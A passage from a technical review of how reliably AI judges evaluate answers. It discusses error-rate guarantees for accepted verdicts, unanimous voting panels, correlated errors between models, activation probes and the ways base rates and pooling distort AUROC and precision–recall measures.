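Simpler rules exceeded the target error rate. Accepting every verdict the judge rated at least 90% probable kept 81–95% of MT-Bench pairs, but 18–25% of those verdicts were wrong. Setting the cut-off where the calibration error rate was 10%, without SCOPE's extra error, led to test error rates of up to 12.4%. Both rules used the probability from a single call, so part of SCOPE's advantage comes from its better score.

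Tied scores also limit coverage. An earlier method, Trust or Escalate, measured agreement among five versions of the prompt, so its score had only three possible values. It could effectively accept only the unanimous group, and it reached 17–23% coverage on MT-Bench, compared with 25–54% for SCOPE. Its more conservative statistical bound probably accounts for some of the gap.

### What a guarantee on accepted error promises

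SCOPE's guarantee is that at most 10% of accepted verdicts should be wrong on average, over many rounds of drawing a calibration set, choosing a cut-off and judging a new item. Any particular batch can have a higher error rate. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration and new items are interchangeable, as if someone had shuffled one pool and split it.

That assumption fails easily in practice. When Badshah and colleagues chose the cut-off on RewardBench and applied it to MT-Bench or Chatbot Arena, which are harder, 15–20% of the accepted verdicts were wrong. When they chose it on one of the harder benchmarks and applied it to RewardBench, the error rate was 3.5–6.7%, but SCOPE set aside many verdicts it could have accepted.

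The guarantee can also fail slightly when the assumption holds, for example when many scores are tied. Suppose the only score is the swap check from the worked example and the target is 10%. The true error rate on stable pairs is 10.2%, so SCOPE should accept nothing. But a calibration set of 500 pairs will sometimes contain unusually few stable errors, and SCOPE will then accept every stable pair, with an error rate of 10.2%. This should happen a little under 40% of the time. The paper's proof is wrong to treat the new item as interchangeable with the calibration items even after they have determined the cut-off. The excess is tiny here, and it didn't show up in the paper's tests, where scores were nearly continuous and the average error rate stayed within 10% even with 50 calibration labels.

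Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, aim for a stronger guarantee, that the true error rate among accepted verdicts is below the target with 95% confidence. They use the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest error rate that is still plausible given the errors seen, and assume that the calibration items are independent draws from the same source as the new ones. The stronger guarantee lowers coverage. If the calibration set shows no errors, this bound needs 29 accepted verdicts to support a 10% target, while SCOPE needs only 10. Strictly, the bound applies to a cut-off fixed in advance, but the method tries many and keeps the best, so the paper also reports a more cautious version that corrects for the search.

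The judges in this study decide whether a short factual answer is right. If a judge is unsure, it gets the top three web search results and tries again. If it is still unsure, the method sets the item aside. With a 20% error target, the search raised Llama 3.1 8B's coverage from 40% to 85% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. With a 10% target and answers from a stronger model, the four judges covered only 2–11% of the same set. The gold labels in the main results came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference, so the method guarantees agreement with that model's labels, including the wrong ones.

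A guarantee of this kind doesn't identify which accepted verdicts are wrong. A 10% error limit on 880 accepted verdicts allows 88 wrong ones, and their scores are as good as those of the other 792.

When Badshah and colleagues reversed 5% of the calibration labels at random, SCOPE accepted fewer verdicts because some right ones now looked wrong. Llama's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 15%. If the labels instead shared the judge's mistakes, wrong verdicts would look right and SCOPE would accept too many.

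### A judge that abstains on close votes

Dooskin (2026) encountered labels of this second kind in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*. The study comes from Squoosh, which was testing its own product, a judge that predicts the results of A/B tests. In an A/B test, a website shows two versions of a page to different visitors and records which version leads more of them to buy or sign up. Gemini 3 Flash looked at screenshots of both versions from 330 past tests and voted 16–20 times on each test, seeing the images in both orders. The score was the vote margin as a share of all votes, so a 16–4 split gives 0.6.

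Accuracy is not very informative on this data because version B, the new design, won 76% of the tests, so a rule that always picks B would be just as accurate. Dooskin therefore reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level. In addition, 44% of the recorded winners came from tests whose results weren't statistically significant, and the judge agreed more with those doubtful labels than with the labels from significant tests. Dooskin suggests that the judge had learned the same folklore about good web design as the people who recorded the winners.

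| Verdict accepted if | Coverage | Kappa, all labels | Kappa, significant tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Margin at least 0.6 | 49% | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Margin at least 0.8 | 38% | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Unanimous | 25% | 0.27 | 0.17 |

Setting aside close votes seems to help, but stricter cut-offs don't help further. The evidence is weak. For significant tests, only the 0.6 cut-off had a confidence interval that excluded zero, and barely (0.03 to 0.56). It was one of four cut-offs that the company compared after the fact.

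The company then tried the unanimity rule on 109 tests that its calibration runs hadn't used, with the analysis fixed in advance. The judge had already scored about 103 of them once under different settings, so they weren't entirely fresh. It was unanimous on 33 of the 109, close to the expected share, and right on 25 of those, or 75.8%. Version B had won 31 of the 33, so always picking B would have been right 93.9% of the time. The judge chose version A six times and was wrong each time, and it missed both tests that A won. Kappa was −0.10. The company's rule required about 140 unanimous verdicts for a firm conclusion, so the result was inconclusive.

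Any selective accuracy curve can mislead because the accepted items can have a different mix of correct answers from the full set. Accuracy can then rise at low coverage just because the remaining items are easier to guess. A fair comparison applies a simple rule, such as always picking B, to the same accepted items.

The unanimous verdicts matched those of an earlier run on all 31 tests covered by both. The judge was perfectly repeatable on these tests but showed no sign of skill. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes from one judge carry about as much information as two independent votes. Fifteen human experts did no better than the judge on 50 tests from the same collection. They agreed with each other fairly well (a kappa of 0.53) but not with the real outcomes (−0.03).

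### Panels that accept only unanimous answers

Votes from different models should be less alike than repeated votes from one model. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested this with four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5). The models were answering questions, not judging, and each answered once. The table shows the results when the panel's answer counts only if all four agree.

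| Benchmark | Accuracy on all questions | Coverage if unanimous | Accuracy if unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (ten-option general knowledge) | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% |

On MATH-500, unanimous answers were almost always correct. On GPQA, about one unanimous answer in four was wrong, and the threshold can't be made stricter than unanimity. But the panel set aside so many GPQA answers that only 6 of its 125 errors were among the unanimous ones, a hidden share of 5%. On GSM8K, the unanimous answers were 98.5% right but contained about half of all the errors. Selective accuracy and the hidden share measure different things, so a high value of one is a poor guide to the other.

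The GPQA figure rests on 26 unanimous answers. Liu read all six that were marked wrong and found that two were correct but in a format the grader didn't recognise. The other four came from habits the models share. In one, all four models gave a reaction's energy per mole, the textbook default, while the gold answer was per gram.

Four models rarely give the same wrong answer to a maths problem. Liu models the share of items with a unanimous wrong answer as the chance that every model errs, multiplied by the chance that they then all give the same wrong answer. When judges choose between two answers, their wrong verdicts always match, so the second chance is 100%. Suppose four judges are each wrong 15% of the time and their errors are as correlated as those of the question-answering models (about 0.47). By the same formula, all four would be wrong together on about 4.4% of items. Accepting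 only unanimous verdicts would then give roughly 94% accuracy at 75% coverage, compared with 99.5% accuracy for the maths panel. The accepted verdicts would still include 29% as many errors as a single judge makes.

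## Errors that one check misses and another finds

The share of errors that stays hidden depends on which check is used. In the example of 1,000 pairs, a swap check misses the 90 stable errors, and another check could find some of them. In the extreme case of a judge that always picks the first answer, a repeat check misses all of its errors and a swap check misses none.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) measured a milder version of this gap in Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. Resending 493 pairwise requests changed the winner 1.4% of the time, while swapping the order of the two options changed it on 8.8% of pairs in one political science study and 8.5% in another. If 15% of Jev's verdicts were wrong and there were no ties, the repeat check would miss 95% of its errors and the swap check 71%. In the second study,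 the average position bias was close to zero, presumably because flips in the two directions cancelled out, so checking only that average would have missed the problem.

### Causes of stable errors

Repeating the question or swapping the order of the answers doesn't reveal a judge's preference for longer answers, because the longer answer stays longer. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open models on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better on the surface is the worse one. The judges agreed with the human label on 48.3% of pairs in a single order and on 45.6% after averaging the two orders. Averaging lowered agreement because the judges' preference for one position had partly offset their preference for length. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. To detect the length preference, a check would have to change an answer's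 length without changing its quality.

A judge can also misread a criterion. Rewording the rubric may expose a misreading that depends on the wording, but some misreadings come from how the task is set up. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that judges of AI-written clinical notes tend to check what a note contains and overlook what it leaves out. Its remedy is to have other models list the facts from the consultation and to ask the judge about each one separately. This scored 0.80–0.82 in paired comparisons, compared with 0.67 when the same judge read the whole note at once.

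Several judges can misread a criterion in the same way. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev, the Decider (a similar model) and three ordinary AI judges on the same 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels. On one set of learner essays, 36% of the human ratings were at the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% of the ratings from Jev or any of the three AI judges. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, though they call this explanation exploratory. Comparing Jev and the three AI judges with each other would expose few of these errors. Including the Decider might have exposed more, since one version matched the labels about as often as the human raters did (51.0% against 51.4%).

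Misconceptions that many models share are the hardest to expose. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on answering multiple-choice questions, not on judging. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about nine in ten of the majority's errors, some model gave the correct answer. Flagging every question on which the models disagreed would find those errors, but it would also flag many correct majorities, since even the best model was wrong on almost one question in ten.

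| Cause of a stable error | Repeat the prompt | Swap the answers | Reword the rubric | Ask another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position habit | No | Yes | Rarely | Often |
| Preference for longer answers | No | No | Rarely | If it lacks the habit |
| Misread criterion | No | No | Sometimes | If it reads the criterion differently |
| Misconception shared by many models | No | No | No | Rarely |

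The table shows which checks are likely to expose each cause. For the last row, the only dependable check is comparison with a source outside the models, such as an answer key or a human expert.

### The added value of a second check

A second check is useful if it flags errors that the first one missed. Its added value is the share of those errors that it flags. Its drawback is false alarms, measured as the share of correct verdicts passed by the first check that the second one flags.

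Suppose a second judge looks at the 880 pairs that passed the swap check in the worked example, and every disagreement with the first judge raises a flag. It disagrees on 36 of the 90 stable errors and 79 of the 790 stable correct verdicts. The added value is 40% and the price is 10%. A reviewer has 115 more pairs to read and finds 36 errors in them, compared with about 12 in 115 stable pairs chosen at random. The two checks together leave 54 errors hidden out of 150, or 36%:

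hidden share after both checks = hidden share after the first × (1 − added value)

The second check's AUROC on the stable verdicts alone is ½ × (1 + 0.40 − 0.10) = 0.65, compared with 0.5 for the swap check.

How much a check adds depends on which check came first. For a judge like Jev, whose verdicts rarely change between identical requests, repeating the prompt would add almost nothing after a swap check, but a swap check would add a lot after repeating the prompt.

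*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults, such as a swapped unit or a skipped laboratory check, in records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A majority vote of AI judges caught 87% of the faults, a rule-based checker caught 71%, and the two together caught 97%. The checker therefore found about three quarters of the 13% that the judges missed. This is slightly above its overall rate of 71%, so the faults the judges missed were not especially hard for the checker to find.

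The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs with a deliberately skipped laboratory check. A step-by-step checker flagged only 9 of the 587 ordinary agent runs that this grader had accepted, so the extra check created little extra work. In each of the nine, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that would justify the decision.

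A second check usually finds fewer new errors if it resembles the first. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and asked models to find them. Two separate reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one of those reviews plus one by a different model found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. In Song's earlier experiments, a second round of review in the same session produced 62% more false alarms and found no more errors.

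### Signals inside the model

Some checks use more than a model's answers. Tan and colleagues compared several on errors that their models repeated in every sample. The models were answering trivia and science questions rather than judging. The table gives each check's AUROC, averaged over four models and two datasets.

| Method | Repeated errors | Errors that varied |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy over several samples | 0.46 | 0.88 |
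| Probability of the answer's words | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Probe on the model's internal activations | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same probe combined with a second model's | 0.83 | 0.92 |

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is wrong. The probes in the table were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, which is a fairer test of whether they detect errors in general. Adding a second model narrowed the gap between the two columns by about a third. The second model only read the first model's answer and did not write its own, so the check needs only one extra pass.

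A second model seems to help more if it is larger or comes from a different family. For answers by Qwen2.5 7B, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825 on the repeated errors in the science dataset. Combining it with a probe on a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 if the second model came from the same family and 0.845 if it came from another. With second models of 70 billion parameters or more, the figures were 0.869 and 0.879. Most of the improvement therefore came from using a larger model.

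These results matter more as models improve, because the larger models in the study repeated about as many errors as the smaller ones. Probabilities are also a less reliable fallback for models that reason before answering. In Althoubi's tests, a high probability could be associated with correct answers when a model's reasoning mode was off and with wrong answers when it was on.

Probes can also find errors in AI judges. On the adversarial LLMBar pairs, the judges were right 45.6% of the time after averaging over both answer orders, while a probe trained by Mukherjee and Sitaram chose the right answer 84.6% of the time. Part of the probe's accuracy came from length, since it could learn that shorter answers tend to be correct on this set. After they removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, its accuracy was 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled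 labels. The judges therefore contained some information about which answer was better that their verdicts didn't reflect. Taking the majority of five sampled verdicts didn't recover it.

The probe's advantage disappeared on other tasks. On JudgeBench the probe was right 54.8% of the time and the order-averaged verdict 54.5%, and on a set of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness the probe was worse (55.5% against 58.2%). The probe also gave no benefit when judges scored one answer at a time, with no second answer to compare for length or order. The gain was largest on benchmarks where answer length alone predicted the human label. A small labelled sample can show whether length predicts the label before anyone trains a probe.

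Radharapu and colleagues trained probes on judges and compared them with a vote over ten samples. On JudgeBench, the probes' confidence matched the judges' accuracy more closely than the vote's did for all six standard judges. On RewardBench, where the judges are usually right, the probes were too cautious and did worse than the vote for five of the six.

### Errors in near-unanimous panels

When a panel of different models votes, an error that most of them share looks like a safe verdict. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* designed its SCUR score partly for this case. SCUR starts from the probability each judge gives its verdict and fits a statistical model that separates the strength of the panel's preference on an item from each judge's own tendencies. It then calculates three signals:

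- Preference uncertainty is high when the panel's average predicted probability is close to an even split.
- Measurement cross-entropy is high when a judge's stated probability differs from what the other judges' responses predict, or when the judge is itself unsure.
- Perturbation sensitivity estimates how far a swap or a changed rubric would move the judges' probabilities for that item.

SCUR predicts the third signal, sensitivity, from the fitted model instead of counting flips on the item. Sensitivity partly repeats the first signal, because a preference near an even split moves more than a strong one. SCUR converts each signal to a percentile among unlabelled reference items and combines them so that one very high percentile can raise the whole score. On one Chatbot Arena item, every judge preferred the answer the human label marked as worse. The uncertainty and cross-entropy percentiles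 were only 65 and 48, but the sensitivity percentile was almost 100, and the SCUR score was 0.97 out of 1.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* tested SCUR on items where at least 80% of the judges agreed. SCUR had a higher average AUROC than four simpler scores on all five benchmarks, with the clearest lead on the three large ones. A related test used only items where the panel's average probability for one answer was at least 0.8. On Chatbot Arena, SCUR's AUROC was 0.676, compared with 0.596 for the best alternative. On LLMBar it was 0.539, close to chance, and on LLMEval² each test split had only three to five errors. SCUR can therefore rank some of the errors that voting misses, but at an AUROC of 0.676 most of them are still mixed in with correct verdicts.

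### Do other models make the same mistakes?

Findings differ on how well a second model works as a check. Tan and colleagues built their combined probe because they found little overlap between models' errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample. Other studies found that models share errors far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or architecture tend to make the same mistakes, and that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors.

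Overlap can be small and still be far above chance, because the two figures compare the shared errors with different things. Suppose two judges each make stable errors on 90 of 1,000 pairs. If their errors were unrelated, the second judge would repeat about 9% of the first judge's errors, or 8 of them. If it repeats 27, that is more than three times the chance level, but the second judge still exposes the other 63, for an added value of 70%. The multiple of chance is the overlap divided by the second judge's own error rate:

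multiple of chance = share of the first judge's errors repeated ÷ second judge's error rate

The same reasoning applies to the 9.6% overlap. If Llama repeated a wrong answer on 3% of all the questions, 9.6% would be more than three times chance, which would show that the models' errors are related. Llama would still be an excellent check, because it would miss only 9.6% of the first model's errors.

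Zhang and colleagues found 159 finance questions and variants, out of 4,264, on which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were both consistently wrong. They expected 45 by chance, so the observed number was 3.5 times as high. But 45 is about what chance would give if each model were wrong 10% of the time, and only about 5% of each model's answers were consistently wrong. At that rate, chance would give about 12, and the observed number would be about 13 times as high.

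At a rate of 5%, each model in that study would have made roughly 225 stable errors on these items, so the other model repeated about 70% of them. By this estimate, comparing models would detect about 30% of these errors, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does not detect them. The same question can appear in several variants, so the 4,264 items provide less evidence than the same number of distinct questions would.

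### Overlap between judges

Two studies measured overlap between judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, collected verdicts from ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, on 1,133 pairs of answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. With n judges and an average correlation r, the panel carries as much information as this many independent judges:

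effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For ten judges this is 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.206), or 3.5. The figure describes how much the average vote would vary by chance. It doesn't mean that three or four judges could replace the panel.

More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91–93% of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. At an error rate of about 8%, this means each judge would have repeated around 60% of another's errors. Together, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

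Wrong gold labels could explain some of this. If 3 in 100 labels were wrong and all three judges gave the right answer on those pairs, more than a third of their apparent errors would be correct verdicts that all three shared. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label noise by reversing up to 10% of the labels, and the average correlation barely changed. But that test used the open models, which were wrong on more than a third of pairs, so a few bad labels would affect their results much less than those of judges that are wrong on 8%.

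Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors that Jev was most confident about from each of seven sets of human ratings and checked how three AI judges ruled on the same cases. The judges repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96.0%. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and label. The judges also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of the Decider's.

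| First model and comparison | Share of its errors repeated | Expected by chance | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions (stable errors) | about 70% | about 5% | about 13 |
| Three frontier judges (all errors) | about 60% | about 8% | 7.7 |
| Jev and three AI judges (most confident errors) | 96.0% | 50.3% | 1.9 |
| The Decider and three AI judges (most confident errors) | 86.5% | 47.9% | 1.8 |

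Jev has the highest overlap but the second-lowest multiple. Chance overlap is 50% in that study, so the multiple can't go above 2. A reader who saw only the multiples would think that the AI judges were a better check on Jev than the frontier judges were on one another.

Rao and Callison-Burch chose these errors by confidence rather than by repeating the prompt, which would probably have exposed few of them. The Decider gave the same verdict in both runs on every repeated case, and only about 3% of Jev's verdicts on a set of chemistry answers changed at all in five runs. The most confident errors are also the ones other models are most likely to share. Across all of Jev's errors, the share that other models also made was above the expected level by 19–34 percentage points on six of the seven sets and by 9 points on the learner essays.

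Here too, some of the apparent errors may not be real ones. On sets with several human raters, the raters disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. If the gold labels in those cases are close to random, several judges that reach the same sensible verdict will appear to share a mistake.

The studies that disagree also measured different things. Tan and colleagues counted an overlap only if Llama gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and free-form questions have many possible wrong answers. Judges choose from only a few verdicts, so two judges that are both wrong usually agree. Llama 3.1 70B was also five times the size of the model it was checking. The trivia and science questions had clear answers, while many of the judging tasks depend on taste. The studies of judges are the better guide for checking one AI judge with another.

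### Independence and accuracy

A second judge with very different errors isn't always the best choice. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of frontier judges had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the open models, which were right on about 66% of pairs. The table compares a second frontier judge (error correlation 0.56) with an open model (0.07) as checks on a frontier judge that is wrong on 8 of every 100 pairs. Each check flags a pair when it disagrees with the first judge.

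| Second judge | Errors exposed, out of 8 | Correct verdicts flagged, out of 92 | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another frontier judge (92% accurate) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50% |
| An open model (66% accurate) | 4.4 | 30.4 | 13% |

The open model flags slightly more errors but almost ten times as many correct verdicts. A third of its verdicts are wrong, and most of those contradict a correct verdict by the first judge. Exactly half of the verdicts the frontier judge flags are errors, as the two-call identity implies for two equally accurate judges.

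Voting shows a similar trade-off. Adding five open models to six frontier judges doubled the effective number of judges on those 400 pairs from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

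## How the judge's overall error rate changes the measures

A check can look excellent on one judge and poor on another just because the judges make errors at different rates. To isolate this effect, the table applies the same hypothetical check to 1,000 verdicts from each of three judges. The check is separate from the deployed verdict, such as a second model that reads each verdict and flags the doubtful ones. Suppose it flags 40% of the judges' errors and 7.06% of their correct verdicts, the same shares as the swap check in the worked example.

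| | 3% wrong | 15% wrong | 35% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts flagged | 80 | 120 | 186 |
| Share of flags that are errors | 15% | 50% | 75% |
| Error rate among unflagged verdicts | 2.0% | 10.2% | 25.8% |
| Ratio of those two rates | 7.6 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| AURC | 0.020 | 0.105 | 0.267 |
| Odds ratio | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Hidden share | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.665 | 0.665 | 0.665 |

The odds ratio, the hidden share and AUROC are the same in every column because they depend only on the 40% detection rate and the 7.06% false alarm rate. The other measures also depend on how many verdicts are wrong. The most accurate judge gets 970 of its 1,000 verdicts right, so the check flags 68 correct verdicts and only 12 wrong ones. With the least accurate judge, three in four flagged verdicts are wrong, but so are more than a quarter of the verdicts that pass the check.

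Anyone who knows the two shares can work out what to expect from a judge with a different error rate:

share of flags that are errors = e × w ÷ (e × w + (1 − e) × r)

Here e is the judge's overall error rate, w is the share of wrong verdicts that are flagged, and r is the share of right verdicts that are flagged. For a judge that is wrong 8% of the time, the formula gives 33%.

This works only if w and r stay the same, and they often won't. If the error rate rises because the items are harder, the judge will probably also be less consistent on the items it gets right, which raises r. If it falls because a better model makes fewer careless slips, the remaining errors are more likely to be stable, which lowers w.

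### Two-call checks tie the measures together

In a check with two calls and two possible verdicts, w and r can't stay fixed while the error rate changes. The share of flags that are errors is always 50%, so the hidden share and AUROC change instead. The table shows four judges that each flip on 12% of pairs.

| Base error rate | Error rate on flipped verdicts | Stable errors per 100 pairs | Hidden share | AUROC |
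|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 4 | 40% | 0.767 |
| 15% | 50% | 9 | 60% | 0.665 |
| 20% | 50% | 14 | 70% | 0.613 |
| 35% | 50% | 29 | 83% | 0.540 |

The check flagged the same number of pairs for the most and least accurate judges, and the flags were right equally often. The judges differ only in their number of stable errors. A study could still truthfully report that inconsistency predicts errors much better for the most accurate judge (AUROC 0.767) than for the least accurate (0.540). But at a fixed flip rate, only accuracy can change this AUROC, so reporting it as a separate finding about the check counts the same fact twice.

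### Precision–recall curves

Some studies plot a precision–recall curve instead of an ROC curve. Precision is the share of flags that are errors, and recall is the share of errors that are flagged. The area under either curve sums up the whole ranking in one number. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) show in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that a random ranking always has an AUROC of 0.5, but its area under the precision–recall curve equals the share of positives, which here is the base error rate.

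Even the worst possible ranking gets some area. Boyd, Santos Costa and colleagues (2012), in *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation*, prove that if a share p of the items are positive, the area is at least:

minimum area = 1 + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p) ÷ p

The minimum exists because there are only so many correct verdicts to flag by mistake. Once a ranking has flagged all of them, every further flag is a real error, so precision must rise.

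The choice of positive class matters even more. If a study counts correct verdicts as positives and ranks verdicts by consistency, p is the judge's accuracy, which is usually high. The table shows the check described above with each choice of positive class.

| Base error rate | Positive class | Worst ranking | Random ranking | The check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Errors | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
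| 15% | Errors | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 35% | Errors | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| 3% | Correct verdicts | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 15% | Correct verdicts | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 35% | Correct verdicts | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

For the judge with a 15% error rate, the same check has an average precision of 0.33 when wrong verdicts are the positive class and 0.90 when right verdicts are. For the judge with a 3% error rate, with right verdicts as the positive class, even a ranking that put every wrong verdict above every right one would have an average precision of 0.89.

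Boyd and colleagues suggest subtracting the minimum possible area and rescaling so that the worst ranking scores 0 and the best scores 1. With errors as positives, this turns the check's areas into 0.07, 0.27 and 0.46. They warn that the adjustment reduces the effect of the base rate but doesn't remove it, as the differences among these three areas show.

Researchers disagree about whether the dependence on the base rate is a flaw. Saito and Rehmsmeier consider it useful. In their example, a classifier catches 60% of positives and wrongly flags 40% of negatives. Its precision is 0.6 when half of the items are positive and 0.33 when a quarter are, but its accuracy is 0.6 in both cases. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that the dependence is generally undesirable for comparing models.

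Both positions make sense for AI judges because they serve different needs. A reviewer wants to know what share of flags will be false at the judge's actual error rate, and precision gives that directly. But when someone compares checks across judges with different error rates, the area mostly reflects those error rates.

### Pooling easy and hard items

AUROC doesn't depend on the number of errors, but it depends on which items a study mixes together. Suppose a test set has 500 easy items, where the judge is wrong 5% of the time and the consistency check flags 10% of verdicts, and 500 hard items, where the judge is wrong 35% of the time and the check flags half. If the flags are unrelated to the errors within each group, the AUROC is 0.5 in both. When the groups are pooled, it rises to about 0.59, because the hard items have both more errors and more flags.

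| Items | Errors | Errors flagged | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 2.5 | 475 | 47.5 | 0.50 |
| Hard | 175 | 87.5 | 325 | 162.5 | 0.50 |
| All | 200 | 90 | 800 | 210 | 0.59 |

Over the whole set, the check flags 45% of errors and 26% of correct verdicts, for an AUROC of 0.59. Flagged verdicts also look almost twice as likely to be wrong (30% against 16%). All of this comes from the check flagging more hard items than easy ones. (A two-call check with two possible verdicts can't produce this exact pattern, because half of its flipped verdicts are wrong in every group.)

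Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two effects:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within groups + (1 − λ) × AUROC between groups

Here λ is the share of wrong–right pairs in which both verdicts come from the same group. In the example λ is 43%, the within-group AUROC is 0.5 and the between-group AUROC is 0.664, which gives 0.59 again.

The evidence on how much this matters in practice comes from models answering questions rather than judging. Bulut reconstructed a published type of probe that predicts, after only four tokens of reasoning, whether a model's answer to a maths problem will be right. The probe had an AUROC of 0.849 over all problems but 0.496, about chance, when Bulut compared only attempts at the same problem. It had therefore learned which problems were hard and nothing measurable about the individual attempt. Scoring each attempt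 by how often the model's other attempts at that problem succeeded gave an AUROC of 0.981 over all problems.

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found a smaller gap for a measure of how sure a model is of each word it writes. The measure's AUROC was 0.799 overall and 0.583 when comparing answers to the same question. On average, 99% of the wrong–right pairs came from different questions, so the overall AUROC barely measured how well it separated wrong from right answers to the same question.

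Pooling can also change which method looks best. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) tested confidence scores on four sets of questions about sound, images and video, where accuracy ranged from about 40% to over 80%. When the sets were pooled, asking MiniCPM how likely its answer was to be correct gave an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.650 for the paper's own combined score. When the AUROCs for the four sets were averaged instead, the order reversed, with 0.656 for asking the model and 0.660 for the combined score. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, pooling also hid a failure on the audio questions, where answers that agreed more often across six samples were slightly more likely to be wrong.

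Most judge studies have one deployed verdict per item, so they can't compare attempts at the same item. They can still report AUROC separately for each dataset or task type and average the results. They can also compare the flags with a simple baseline, such as flagging every item in the harder categories. In the example above, sending all 500 hard items to a reviewer would catch 87.5% of the errors. Sending 300 of them, picked at random, would catch 52.5%, compared with 45% for the 300 flags.

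The pooled figure is still useful when nobody knows in advance which items are hard, because a flag that tends to mark hard items helps a reviewer find errors. The flag will stop helping on a new set of items that are all about equally hard.

### The error rate depends on the items too

A judge's base error rate can also vary with the test set. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges that label replies as violating a safety policy or not. Of the 1,000 replies in the test set, 8.3% were violations. The last column of the table gives results for the same judges on a set that is half violations.

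| Judge | Violations missed | Harmless replies wrongly labelled | Error rate, 8.3% violations | Error rate, 50% violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24% | 14.5% | 15.3% | 19.3% |
| B | 43% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 25.5% |

Judge B makes fewer errors on the first set and more on the second, though neither judge has changed. Every measure that uses the base error rate also shifts with the mix of items. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on violations and the accuracy on harmless replies, so it doesn't depend on the mix. It is 0.81 for judge A and 0.75 for judge B. The AUROC of a yes/no flag is the same calculation, with wrong and right verdicts as the two classes.

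They consider ordinary accuracy suitable for pairwise choices, where the correct answer is equally likely to come first or second. The two positions are equally likely only if someone has randomised the order. In the standard version of RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, the better answer always comes first, so Cohen's kappa is zero for every judge. This is because the agreement expected by chance equals the share of pairs in which the judge picks the first answer, which is also its accuracy. When Norman and colleagues randomised the order, their judges' kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

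### The same judges on different benchmarks

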